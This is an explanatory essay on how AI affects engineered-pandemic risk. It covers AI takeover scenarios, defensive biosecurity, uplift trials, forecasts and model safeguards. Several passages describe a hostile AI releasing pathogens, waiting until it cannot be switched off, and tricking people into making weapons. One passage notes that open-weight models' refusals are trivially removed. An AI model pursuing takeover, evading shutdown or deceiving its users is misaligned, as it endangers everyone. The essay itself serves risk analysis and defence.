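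The AI has effectively won by that point. Good respirators in every home would have left more survivors for the drones to kill, but it is hard to believe that people would have kept control of the planet. AI 2027 presents this as one of many possible futures and describes its forecasts as much less certain after 2026, so the details don't matter much. The important point for the argument is that this AI needs a pathogen much less than Snyder-Beattie's does.

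### What closing one route is worth

An attacker who can't use a pathogen may switch to something else. The value of pandemic defence therefore depends on how good the attacker's alternatives are:

benefit of blocking the pathogen route = chance of success with a pathogen − chance of success by the next-best route

Success here means taking power from people. The numbers below are invented, and only the contrast between the two cases matters.

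| | With a pathogen | By the next-best route | Benefit of blocking the pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, poor alternatives | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Stronger system, good alternatives | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Blocking pathogens removes five-sixths of the danger from the weaker system. That system has no factories or drones, and its hacking alone probably wouldn't bring down governments, so a pathogen is by far its best chance. The stronger system could do almost as well with robots, cyberattacks or political manipulation, so blocking pathogens leaves nine-tenths of the danger.

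No real defence would block pathogens completely. Suppose one halves the chance that a pathogen attack succeeds. The weaker system's best chance of takeover then falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and further improvements keep helping until it reaches 0.05. The stronger system's chance with a pathogen falls from 0.50 to 0.25, but it would switch to another route once that chance dropped below 0.45. Against the stronger system, a half-effective defence therefore lowers the chance of takeover by only 0.05, the same as a perfect one, and most of the effort does nothing to prevent a takeover.

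The average benefit depends on what share of the attempts each kind of system makes. It is 0.15 if weaker and stronger systems each make half, and 0.07 if stronger systems make nine in ten. Nobody has good evidence about these shares. A weaker system that is about to lose its chance may be more willing to gamble, while a stronger one may do better by waiting. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AI could plausibly stage a coup in late 2027 but holds back because people might still be able to switch it off.

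This model treats the routes as separate, although an AI system could combine them. Snyder-Beattie named this as a weakness of his own plan, because cyberattacks or drones would make the biological defences much harder to run. But the defences would also help people resist the rest of the attack. He pointed out that the people who deal with the cyberattacks and shut down data centres would need to be healthy enough to go to work. If an AI system were relying on disease to keep them at home, pandemic defence would also make its cyberattack less likely to succeed, and simple subtraction would understate the benefit.

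The formula also leaves out the harm from failed attacks. With the invented figures, releasing a pathogen fails to bring the weaker system to power 70 per cent of the time, but the pathogen could still kill millions of people. Good defences would save many of them. They might also prevent the attempt, if the system would rather do nothing than accept a 5 per cent chance of taking power by another route. This deterrence is least reliable in the situation Snyder-Beattie describes, where a system expects more powerful rivals soon and would also lose by doing nothing.

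### Defences that have to exist beforehand

Some people who expect very powerful AI soon think biosecurity is a waste of effort. They argue that an aligned system would invent better defences than any human could, and that a hostile one would overwhelm human-built defences by releasing ten diseases in quick succession. Wiblin put this objection to Snyder-Beattie, who thought both predictions too extreme.

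Snyder-Beattie replied mainly that AI speeds up work with information more than it speeds up making physical goods, especially at first. A hostile system might therefore create many biological weapons before friendly systems could make enough masks and air filters, even if the friendly systems were more intelligent. Wiblin joked that a superintelligent adviser would just tell people to wear masks, and Snyder-Beattie imagined that nobody had made any.

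If he is right, the defences are worth far more if people build them before such a system exists. Snyder-Beattie hoped to carry out his plan in about two and a half years. He set that deadline partly because he thought it was achievable, but he also said that even a 10 per cent chance of AI helping to create biological weapons faster would justify hurrying.

The plan assumes that people could stop the attacker after an attack began. That assumption is reasonable for a state, which other countries could defeat, and fairly reasonable for a terrorist whom the whole world was hunting. Snyder-Beattie was less sure that it held for an AI system spread across many servers. Such a system might direct people to make the next weapon while they believed they were making medicines. Stockpiles would eventually run out if the system could keep doing this, so the defences would mainly give people time to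 find it and shut it down.

### Faster science and the period of danger

AI could also increase the biological danger even if no system turned on people and every model refused to help with weapons. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this will happen because AI speeds up science in general. The essay argues against the view that people should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as quickly as possible because an aligned one could protect humanity from engineered pandemics.

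The essay treats the limits of refusals as minor problems. Users can sometimes get around them, and even if one company's model were secure, a competitor's probably wouldn't be. The larger problem is that biology itself advances. The essay gives the example of a scientist who wants to kill everyone. It claims that nobody in 2026 knows enough to do this, but that people would probably learn enough within a century without AI. If AI fits that century of progress into ten years, the scientist could succeed by 2036 without a model's direct help. The essay says it seems impossible to advance biology without also producing the knowledge a weapon-maker needs.

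The essay's argument is about time more than the total amount of risk. The world of 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than the world of 2126 without it, but scientists and governments would have had ten years instead of a hundred to notice the dangers and respond to them.

The length of the dangerous period depends on how fast AI improves. It begins when AI can accelerate biological research and ends when a superintelligence can stop anyone from making such a pathogen. According to the essay, that would require almost complete control over human affairs. If AI improves very quickly, people are exposed to engineered pathogens for less time, but they also have less time to solve alignment, which makes a takeover more likely.

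Pandemic defence would ease that trade-off. The essay doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly. If masks, clean air and detection made the dangerous period survivable, people would have less reason to rush AI development out of fear of pandemics. This benefit doesn't depend on the substitution model, since it would exist even if every hostile AI system used robots instead of viruses.

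The LessWrong essay goes too far when it dismisses the balance between attack and defence as irrelevant. It argues that the ability to make an extinction-level pathogen will rise above zero whatever the balance is. That is true, but the risk of extinction also depends on how many people the pathogen could reach. Two worlds with the same knowledge of biology could face very different risks if only one had good protective equipment.

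### Replies to the acceleration argument

One commenter complained that the essay described AI speeding up biological research but not the work of managing it, and gave cybersecurity as a counterexample. Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit many software faults, but they can also help repair them, and a careful release gives defenders a head start. The commenter asked why the same couldn't happen in biology, given that AI companies already check their models for biological dangers before release.

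Part of the answer is Jeff Kaufman's point that nobody can patch human bodies like software. Another commenter expected defenders to win in cybersecurity but wasn't confident that they would in biology. The commenter also thought the United States was less prepared for a pandemic than before COVID-19, because public trust in health authorities had collapsed and governments had cut those authorities' budgets. The release checks don't answer the essay's main point either, because they can show whether a particular model helps with a weapon but not what a hundred years of ordinary biology will make possible.

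The same commenter disputed that the danger was new. The commenter argued that some states might have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but had no reason to, so the real worry was terrorist groups. The commenter also accused people who use this argument of applying a standard to AI that they apply to nothing else. The internet had made scientific papers, equipment and like-minded people much easier to find, and the commenter guessed that it had at least quadrupled the risk of someone deliberately making a dangerous pathogen, yet a call in 1995 to shut it down on those grounds would have sounded absurd. The commenter suspected that many people who use the argument really feared an AI takeover and talked about biology because it persuaded more people.

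An author's motives don't make an argument wrong, but it is fair to ask for consistency. Someone who opposes faster AI because it speeds up biology should be at least a little uneasy about faster biology from any cause. The essay partly accepts this. It says general biological research might do more harm than good because of the extinction risk, but that its author has no well-informed view on whether it does.

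The most constructive reply accepted most of the analysis but objected to treating AI progress as something people can only speed up or slow down. It suggested that developers could steer AI towards defence, for instance by collecting data and training models for monitoring. Governments could use AI to foresee dangerous technologies, watch for the early steps of a biological attack and detect hazards as they appear. The commenter thought this could provide a lot of time, though not an unlimited amount. Better monitoring would also give governments more power to watch people, so the commenter wanted narrow systems that could be shown to do only biological monitoring.

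### Favouring defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a general version of this idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wanted people to speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, instead of speeding up or slowing down all technology. He called this d/acc, where the d stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. Clean indoor air is a good example because it protects everyone in a room without anyone having to identify an attacker or watch the public.

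In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applied the idea to that scenario's race ending. He argued that air cleaning could stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles, and that the technology was still far from its theoretical limits. If enough places also sequenced viruses in real time, a bioweapon would be unlikely to spread through the world's population undetected. He thought this would work even against several pathogens at once.

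Buterin also found the scenario inconsistent. By 2030, the world it describes has microscopic robots and plans to surround the sun with satellites, yet people are about as vulnerable to an airborne disease as they are now. If technology improves that quickly, he argued, there is reason to hope that people could also install air cleaning and detection widely.

Buterin's argument is a good criticism of the pathogen attack, and it partly answers Snyder-Beattie's worry about slow manufacturing, since a world that makes a million robots a month could presumably make air filters. But in the race ending the AI runs those factories. It would have no reason to build defences against its own weapon, and it might build ones it could switch off. Buterin's argument also doesn't address the drones. It works better in a world where people still control most production, or where several AI systems compete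 and some side with humans.

### What AI companies support, and why

OpenAI has adopted Buterin's vocabulary, or something very close to it. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme under the heading of "defensive acceleration". It gives selected outside developers access to GPT-Rosalind, a restricted life-sciences model, to build biodefence tools. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that the company also opened the model to some US government agencies and allied partners. One early partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is using it to speed up vaccine development, including for an Ebola strain that had no licensed vaccine. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI pays the access costs, and two other partners use the model to improve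 DNA screening.

OpenAI explained its reasons more fully the next month in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company says it wants to build the best defensive uses with trusted partners before less responsible people can use similar abilities for harm. The plan covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate misuse, and notes that many biological dangers have causes unrelated to AI. It does not mention an AI system using a pathogen on its own initiative, although OpenAI's highest biological threshold covers a system that could make a pathogen without human help.

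OpenAI has also invested in a biosecurity company. Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News* reports that in late 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to design antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens. Unlike a grant, this investment could make OpenAI money.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, made a larger pledge in March 2026, promising to give away $1 billion within a year, as Beaty (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, put biosecurity in a programme called AI Resilience, alongside the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on children. The stated aim is to prepare society for both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks. The $1 billion also has to cover curing diseases, economic work and community projects, and Taylor gave no separate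 figure for biosecurity.

The same foundation also funds general biology. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for open scientific datasets. Read strictly, the LessWrong essay implies that these grants speed up the science that would eventually make extinction-level pathogens possible. But one of the first projects will collect data on how the body absorbs drugs, which seems much more useful for developing treatments than for planning an attack. Examples like this support Buterin's view that people can choose, at least to some extent, which parts of science to accelerate.

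OpenAI and Anthropic are both contributing to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, on top of the government's £100 million. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that they will add up to £200 million in credits and access to their models rather than cash. That may be very valuable to a team designing vaccines or analysing sequences. It also costs the companies less than the stated amount, since providing a service normally costs less than its list price, and it may win them customers.

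Little of this support meets the most urgent need implied by the takeover argument. If Snyder-Beattie is right that hostile AI systems could design weapons faster than friendly ones could manufacture protection, the priority is to make masks and air-cleaning equipment now. OpenAI lists respiratory protection and clean air among the things AI might help with. Model credits can help an engineer improve a respirator, but someone still has to pay a factory to make millions of them.

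## How much AI adds to the risk of an engineered pandemic

People who disagree about where to draw the line between AI safety and biosecurity often disagree about how much danger AI adds. If it adds very little, biosecurity specialists can treat a chatbot much as they treat a textbook, and concentrate on masks and DNA screening. But if most future attackers would fail without AI, leaving AI models to another field is hard to defend. Funders who think most attacks would depend on AI also have more reason to pay for safeguards in models.

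Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have AI with people who have only the tools they would otherwise use. Many of the best-known results about AI and biology have no comparison group because they come from tests of a model's knowledge. These tests are easy to run, and developers can repeat them for every new model. Other kinds of evidence take more work and answer different questions.

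| Evidence | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model or a person answers hard biology questions | Whether the model knows what experts know | Whether a user could act on the answers |
| Planning study | People write a plan with or without a model, and experts grade it | Whether AI leads to better plans | Whether the plan would work |
| Laboratory trial | People attempt practical tasks with or without a model | Whether AI changes what people can do | Motive, buying materials and carrying out an attack |
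| Forecast | Informed people estimate the chance of an outbreak | How they weigh all the evidence together | Whether they are right |

### Plans and test scores

In the best-known planning study, published in 2024 by Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, 36 people planned imaginary biological attacks. Some could use the internet and one of two language models, while others had only the internet. The plans were about equally poor either way. Those made with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans and those made with the other slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. This fits Batalis's view that the chatbots of 2023 might offer no advantage over an internet search. But participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, and those models are now long out of date.

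Knowledge tests changed views of this risk in 2025. The most influential is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that a typical question describes a failed experiment, often with a photograph, and offers up to ten possible explanations. Several may be right, and test-takers get marks only if they choose all the right ones and no others.

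The test is meant to capture tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire by doing the work. Sceptics had long said that a lack of this knowledge, more than a lack of facts, kept amateurs from making biological weapons. Virologists who answered questions only in their own specialities averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model scored about twice that in early 2025, and the best teams of virologists scored about 40 per cent. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

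Moulange thinks this refutes the claim that tacit knowledge would always stop amateurs, though he accepts that no written test can measure how well somebody handles laboratory equipment. The marking probably understates the experts' ability, since a virologist who spots two of three causes scores nothing but would be partway to fixing a real experiment. The comparison between people and models is still fair, because the same rule applies to both.

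A model's high score doesn't show that a beginner could make use of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could, using 57 novices, ten from subjects such as English and philosophy and 47 with a background in science or engineering. They worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer. Some had several leading models from mid-2025, and some had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

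AI helped novices a great deal on the Virology Capabilities Test, where those with AI scored 27.7 per cent and those without it scored 5.1 per cent. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

Novices answered about 5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, which makes them roughly three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe AI-assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly. The effect is still large, though novices with AI got more than four in five questions wrong.

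The models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58 per cent without AI and 53 per cent with it. The researchers suspect the advantage from AI disappeared because they had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the relevant information. But this result is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

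### A trial in a working laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest study of novices' hands-on laboratory work at a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

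Participants worked alone, four hours a day for eight weeks, on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Success in the trial meant completing the three core tasks. Four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of those without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded.

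Most specialists had expected something quite different. In a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists knew the work best but were furthest out, predicting 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

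The trial was too small to rule out that AI made a difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the comparison. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

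After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more out of the data. It estimates that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, and the estimated chance that it helped at all is about 86 per cent. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful figure, because it makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for the AI models and users in the trial.

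The details also suggest that AI gave some help. Of people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of people without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of those steps.

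Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why a model can pass the test while its user fails

Test questions, usually written by experts, already describe the problem in the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory needs some knowledge to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's answer makes sense and carry it out. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices failed to get the most out of the models even on tasks with no laboratory work.

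Some of the difficulty was physical. YouTube's popularity with the novices suggests that they wanted to watch somebody do the work, and text is a poor substitute for that. But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues report that AI users chose their materials faster than the other group but were no more likely to choose the right ones.

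A more knowledgeable model could help novices a lot if the failure came mainly from wrong answers, but only a little if it came mainly from poor hands-on skills. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review of the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. It concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also reports that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, with newer models giving correct recommendations where the older ones had gone wrong.

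This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models of late 2026. A new trial might still have the same result, because participants could misunderstand good advice or fail to carry it out. No published trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models in a laboratory.

Trials like this are hard to run at the pace of AI development. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, the study took four people over a year and cost $1.9 million. METR's account comes from a member of the trial team. Developers launched four leading models during the study. METR would like such trials to happen about twice a year, with cheaper tests in between. Knowledge tests used to be enough by themselves, because a model that did worse than experts was probably not very dangerous. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't establish whether a model is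 dangerous. This is a large part of why developers have adopted stricter safeguards without proof that their models are dangerous.

Even a large effect on laboratory tasks would not lead directly to more attacks. Participants in the trial were given the building and the materials, and they worked on separate tasks that they didn't have to combine into one project. Abi Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that the virus in the trial was simpler than influenza. She argues that an attacker has to get a long series of steps right, so the chance of failure builds up quickly. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole series works less than 1 per cent of the time. AI might help with some steps, but she expects the overall odds of success to remain extremely low.

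Her arithmetic is right, but it can also make AI look more dangerous. If AI made one of the seven steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would double, from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. If instead it multiplied the chance at every step by 1.42, the trial's estimate for a typical task, each step would work 71 per cent of the time and the whole series about 9 per cent, nearly 12 times as often as before. An individual attacker would still probably fail, but a government worried about many possible attackers would care about the increase.

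The trial does not support a twelvefold gain. Hong and colleagues used the same model to estimate the gain on all three core tasks together and found it to be 1.32-fold, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The twelvefold figure assumes that AI helps equally at every step and that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. In practice, someone good at one laboratory task is probably good at others, and no AI model in the trial could make up for a missing laboratory.

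### Novices and trained biologists

Most studies focus on novices because there are so many of them, and because it would be alarming if an untrained person could make a dangerous virus. But people with some training might gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and carry out a procedure once they understand it. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why trained researchers have worked successfully with AI while the novices in their trial struggled.

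There is a little direct evidence. In January 2024 OpenAI published a planning study of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model improved the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither improvement was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a planning trial of Claude Mythos Preview that found a larger effect. Biologists with doctorates got 64 per cent of the available marks with AI and 37 per cent with only the internet, although the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

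Both were planning exercises on paper, and there has been no large laboratory trial with trained people. METR points out that a trial with expert teams would be much harder to run than one with novices, because experts are hard to recruit and there is no agreement on what would count as success in truly new research. Such research could also be dangerous.

Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and a trained biologist's from 10 to 20 per cent. In this invented example, the novice's chance triples while the biologist's only doubles, but helping one malicious biologist adds as much danger as helping 50 malicious novices. Which group deserves more attention depends on how many people in each would want to try. The five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026 all involved working scientists, though this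 may be partly because developers are more likely to notice sophisticated requests than hopeless ones.

Moulange also worries about governments, and told 80,000 Hours that AI might help even Russia build something worse than anyone has seen before. A state programme already has experts, laboratories and money, so a chatbot that explains basic methods would add almost nothing. The programme would gain more from tools that can design things its scientists could not.

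### Tools that design new biology

Biological AI models have little to do with the trials of novices. For now, these tools mostly help people who already know what they want. In Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and could not make much sense of the results. A chatbot could define the terms for her, but doing anything with the information would have taken much more effort.

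In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing AI tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus from scratch. A shortage of suitable data was one of the main obstacles. Later that year, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported working AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria.

Moulange regards this as a step change, because it was the first time an AI-designed genome had proved both new and functional. Some of the designs did better in the laboratory than the best known natural viruses of their kind. He rejects the common saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist. Engineers have made materials stronger than any natural one, and he sees no reason biology should be different.

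The result only partly supersedes the Academies' conclusion. According to Moulange, the most unusual design differed by about 7 per cent from anything known in nature, so the model was producing new members of a known family. These viruses are also small. A pathogen that could cause a human pandemic would have to enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass from person to person, and the experiment did not test whether a model could design a virus that does all three. Expert laboratories also did the work openly, so it is better evidence of what well-equipped scientists may be able to do in a few years than of what a terrorist can do now.

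Moulange told Transformer that he, like Batalis, expects AI agents to run such tools for people who ask in ordinary language. The studies of novices mostly tested chatbots that people questioned directly, so they can't show how much novices would gain from such agents.

### Why attacks are so rare

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main thing preventing biological attacks, or there should have been more of them by now. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Batalis told the magazine that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

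This suggests that willingness is at least as scarce as skill. AI could still add to the risk by giving many more people the skill, because more of them will then also have the wish to use it, however rare that wish is. Toby Ord makes this point about wider access to biotechnology. Dario Amodei makes much the same argument about AI in an essay that Transformer quotes, where he worries that AI could provide the intelligence that malicious but otherwise average people lack. Others conclude that AI will make little difference because it doesn't create terrorists.

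If AI makes more people capable of a biological attack, attacks could become more common even if the wish to commit one stays rare. At the current rate, American universities would produce about 250,000 biology doctorates in 25 years, and one deadly biological attack occurred in a period of that length. If AI gave the same ability to 25 million people, and the wish to use it for an attack was equally rare among them, there would be about 100 such attacks over a similar period. This is only a rough illustration, because one attack is far too little evidence for a reliable rate, and nothing in the Active Site trial suggests that AI can give a novice the ability of someone with a doctorate.

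Past failures can also support either side. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda were both highly motivated and tried to develop biological weapons, but neither came close to causing a pandemic. Moulange says they lacked expertise and made basic mistakes, such as using a harmless vaccine strain where they needed a dangerous one. He thinks an AI model could now help people avoid some of the publicly documented mistakes. On this reading, lack of knowledge protected people in those cases, and AI models weaken that protection.

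The sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 also killed far fewer people than it might have, because its members released the gas badly. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that this practical side of an attack is "a little less well understood", and the magazine notes that most evaluations of AI test how well models can guide people through making a pathogen. Releasing a contagious disease would take less skill than releasing a gas or another weapon that doesn't spread from person to person, because the people infected would pass it on.

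Moulange mentions that Jeff Alstott, a specialist formerly at RAND, testified to a US Senate committee that classified evidence shows some actors want to use biological weapons strategically. If so, the public record understates the interest in such weapons, but people without clearance can't tell by how much.

### What forecasters expect

No experiment covers both the motives of attackers and their chances of success, so any figure for the total risk has to come from people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the main attempt, a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

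The median expert put that chance at 0.3 per cent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. Respondents then said how their forecast would change if AI could do each of 13 things by early 2026. If AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts' median forecast rose to 1.5 per cent, or about one epidemic every 67 years. The generalists gave similar answers.

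The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 80 per cent of the higher figure. Read literally, this means four out of five of the epidemics that experts expected in that situation would come from whatever made it different from the baseline. The survey also covered a world where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It then covered the same world if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders.

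| Assumption about AI | Annual risk | Share above the 0.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| It matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 80% |
| It enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 76% |
| The same, with both precautions | 0.4% | 25% |

These shares are the closest thing available to an estimate of how much of the danger depends on AI, but they come from expert judgement. Nobody has observed enough human-caused epidemics to check whether 0.3 per cent is a sensible baseline. The medians also combine different people's answers, so the typical expert may not have thought that AI would multiply the risk by five. And experts may have taken a high score on the virology test as a sign that AI and biotechnology had advanced in many other ways, in which case their estimates include more than the effect of a chatbot's help.

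The condition has already been met. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. This does not necessarily mean that the annual risk is now 1.5 per cent.

The later survey by Parry and colleagues suggests otherwise. They began it after o3 had passed the test, and they asked about a slightly broader event, since an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage also counted. If specialists had believed that passing the test would make the risk five times as high, their forecasts should have been near 1.5 per cent, but the median was again 0.3 per cent. The two panels were different, and some members of the second may not have known about o3's score. Moulange complains that this is common even among experts. But people seem to have attached more importance to the virology test when a model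 passing it was a distant prospect than after one had done so.

The median forecast in the second survey fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned that AI had not helped novices finish the core tasks. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The middle half of the initial forecasts had ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts brought the forecasters closer together, although a group can converge on a wrong answer.

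Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what the risk would be if a quarter of novices with AI completed the core tasks and only 5 per cent of those without it did. The median forecast was 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the risk, which makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon, predicting that 7 per cent of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

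Forecasters' record gives little reason to trust those numbers. They expected AI to take years longer to match top virologists than it did, and then expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Because they underestimated AI in one case and overestimated it in the other, correcting for the errors isn't simple. The forecasts are also about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and AI's share of the risk of human extinction could be higher or lower. A pathogen that threatened everyone would probably have to be new, and the studies of novices show little about how much AI helps people create one.

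AI's share of the risk also depends on which precautions people take. In the influenza scenario, AI accounts for about three-quarters of the forecast risk if nobody takes either precaution, and one-quarter if AI companies and governments take both.

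## Whether to stop an attack in the model or in the physical world

An AI company can refuse to answer an attacker's question, or a DNA supplier can refuse the order that follows. These precautions can be combined, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected that using both would remove most of the extra risk from AI. People still argue about which should come first, because money and political attention are limited and the answer affects which field should do the work.

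### The stages of an attack

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" towards an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she points out that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, make and test a pathogen, turn it into a weapon and release it. To cause a pandemic, the pathogen would also have to spread. The people who control the safeguards at each stage have quite different jobs.

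| Stage | Main safeguards | Who controls them | Whose field it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Refusals, filters and account checks in chatbots | AI companies | AI safety in the broad sense |
| Design | Limits on biological AI models and their training data | Universities, research institutes and some companies | Unsettled |
| Materials | Synthesis screening | DNA suppliers and makers of DNA-printing machines | Biosecurity |
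| Production | Laboratory rules, staff checks and human approval of automated work | Laboratories and their funders | Biosafety and biosecurity |
| Release | Intelligence work and the ability to trace an attacker | Governments | Biosecurity |
| Spread | Detection, respirators and vaccines | Health agencies | Pandemic preparedness |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* divides responsibility in much the same way and finds a gap in every part. For instance, laboratories have weak controls on automated experiments, and health agencies are short of resources.

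AI companies fully control only the first stage, but an AI agent that took a project from the first question to the laboratory work would take part in the first four, and the company hosting it could stop it at any of them. The companies' limited control is therefore a weaker reason to concentrate on the later stages than it seems.

### What model safeguards can do

Anthropic's access controls, filters and monitoring operate outside the model. Developers also change the model by rewarding it during training when it declines a dangerous request. Some also remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model has less to reveal. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, says developers usually combine several layers of defence, and warns that better techniques may replace some of today's.

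These safeguards can act before anyone has bought anything, as with the grant application that Anthropic blocked. A company can also improve a filter for its users in every country at once, whereas a screening law often takes a long time to prepare and covers only the suppliers that one government can reach.

How much model safeguards help depends on the attacker. Guerra thinks they might stop someone working alone, but she doesn't expect them to slow down a sophisticated state programme. They also can't stop someone who gets the same information from a textbook or a less careful company's model.

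A model also can't detect what its user intends. Even after investigating the scientists whose accounts it closed in 2026, Anthropic couldn't say whether they meant any harm. Much of what an attacker would want to know about a virus is also useful to someone developing a vaccine. If the company relaxes its filters so that they don't obstruct vaccine researchers, it may also help attackers.

### Models that anyone can download

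When a developer publishes an open-weight model, most of its safeguards don't come with it, because filters and account checks run on the company's own computers. The published model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but anyone who downloads it can modify it so that it no longer refuses.

RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities comparable to those of the leading models. Guerra said that removing their safeguards was cheap and "actually pretty trivial", and that many capable people could do it.

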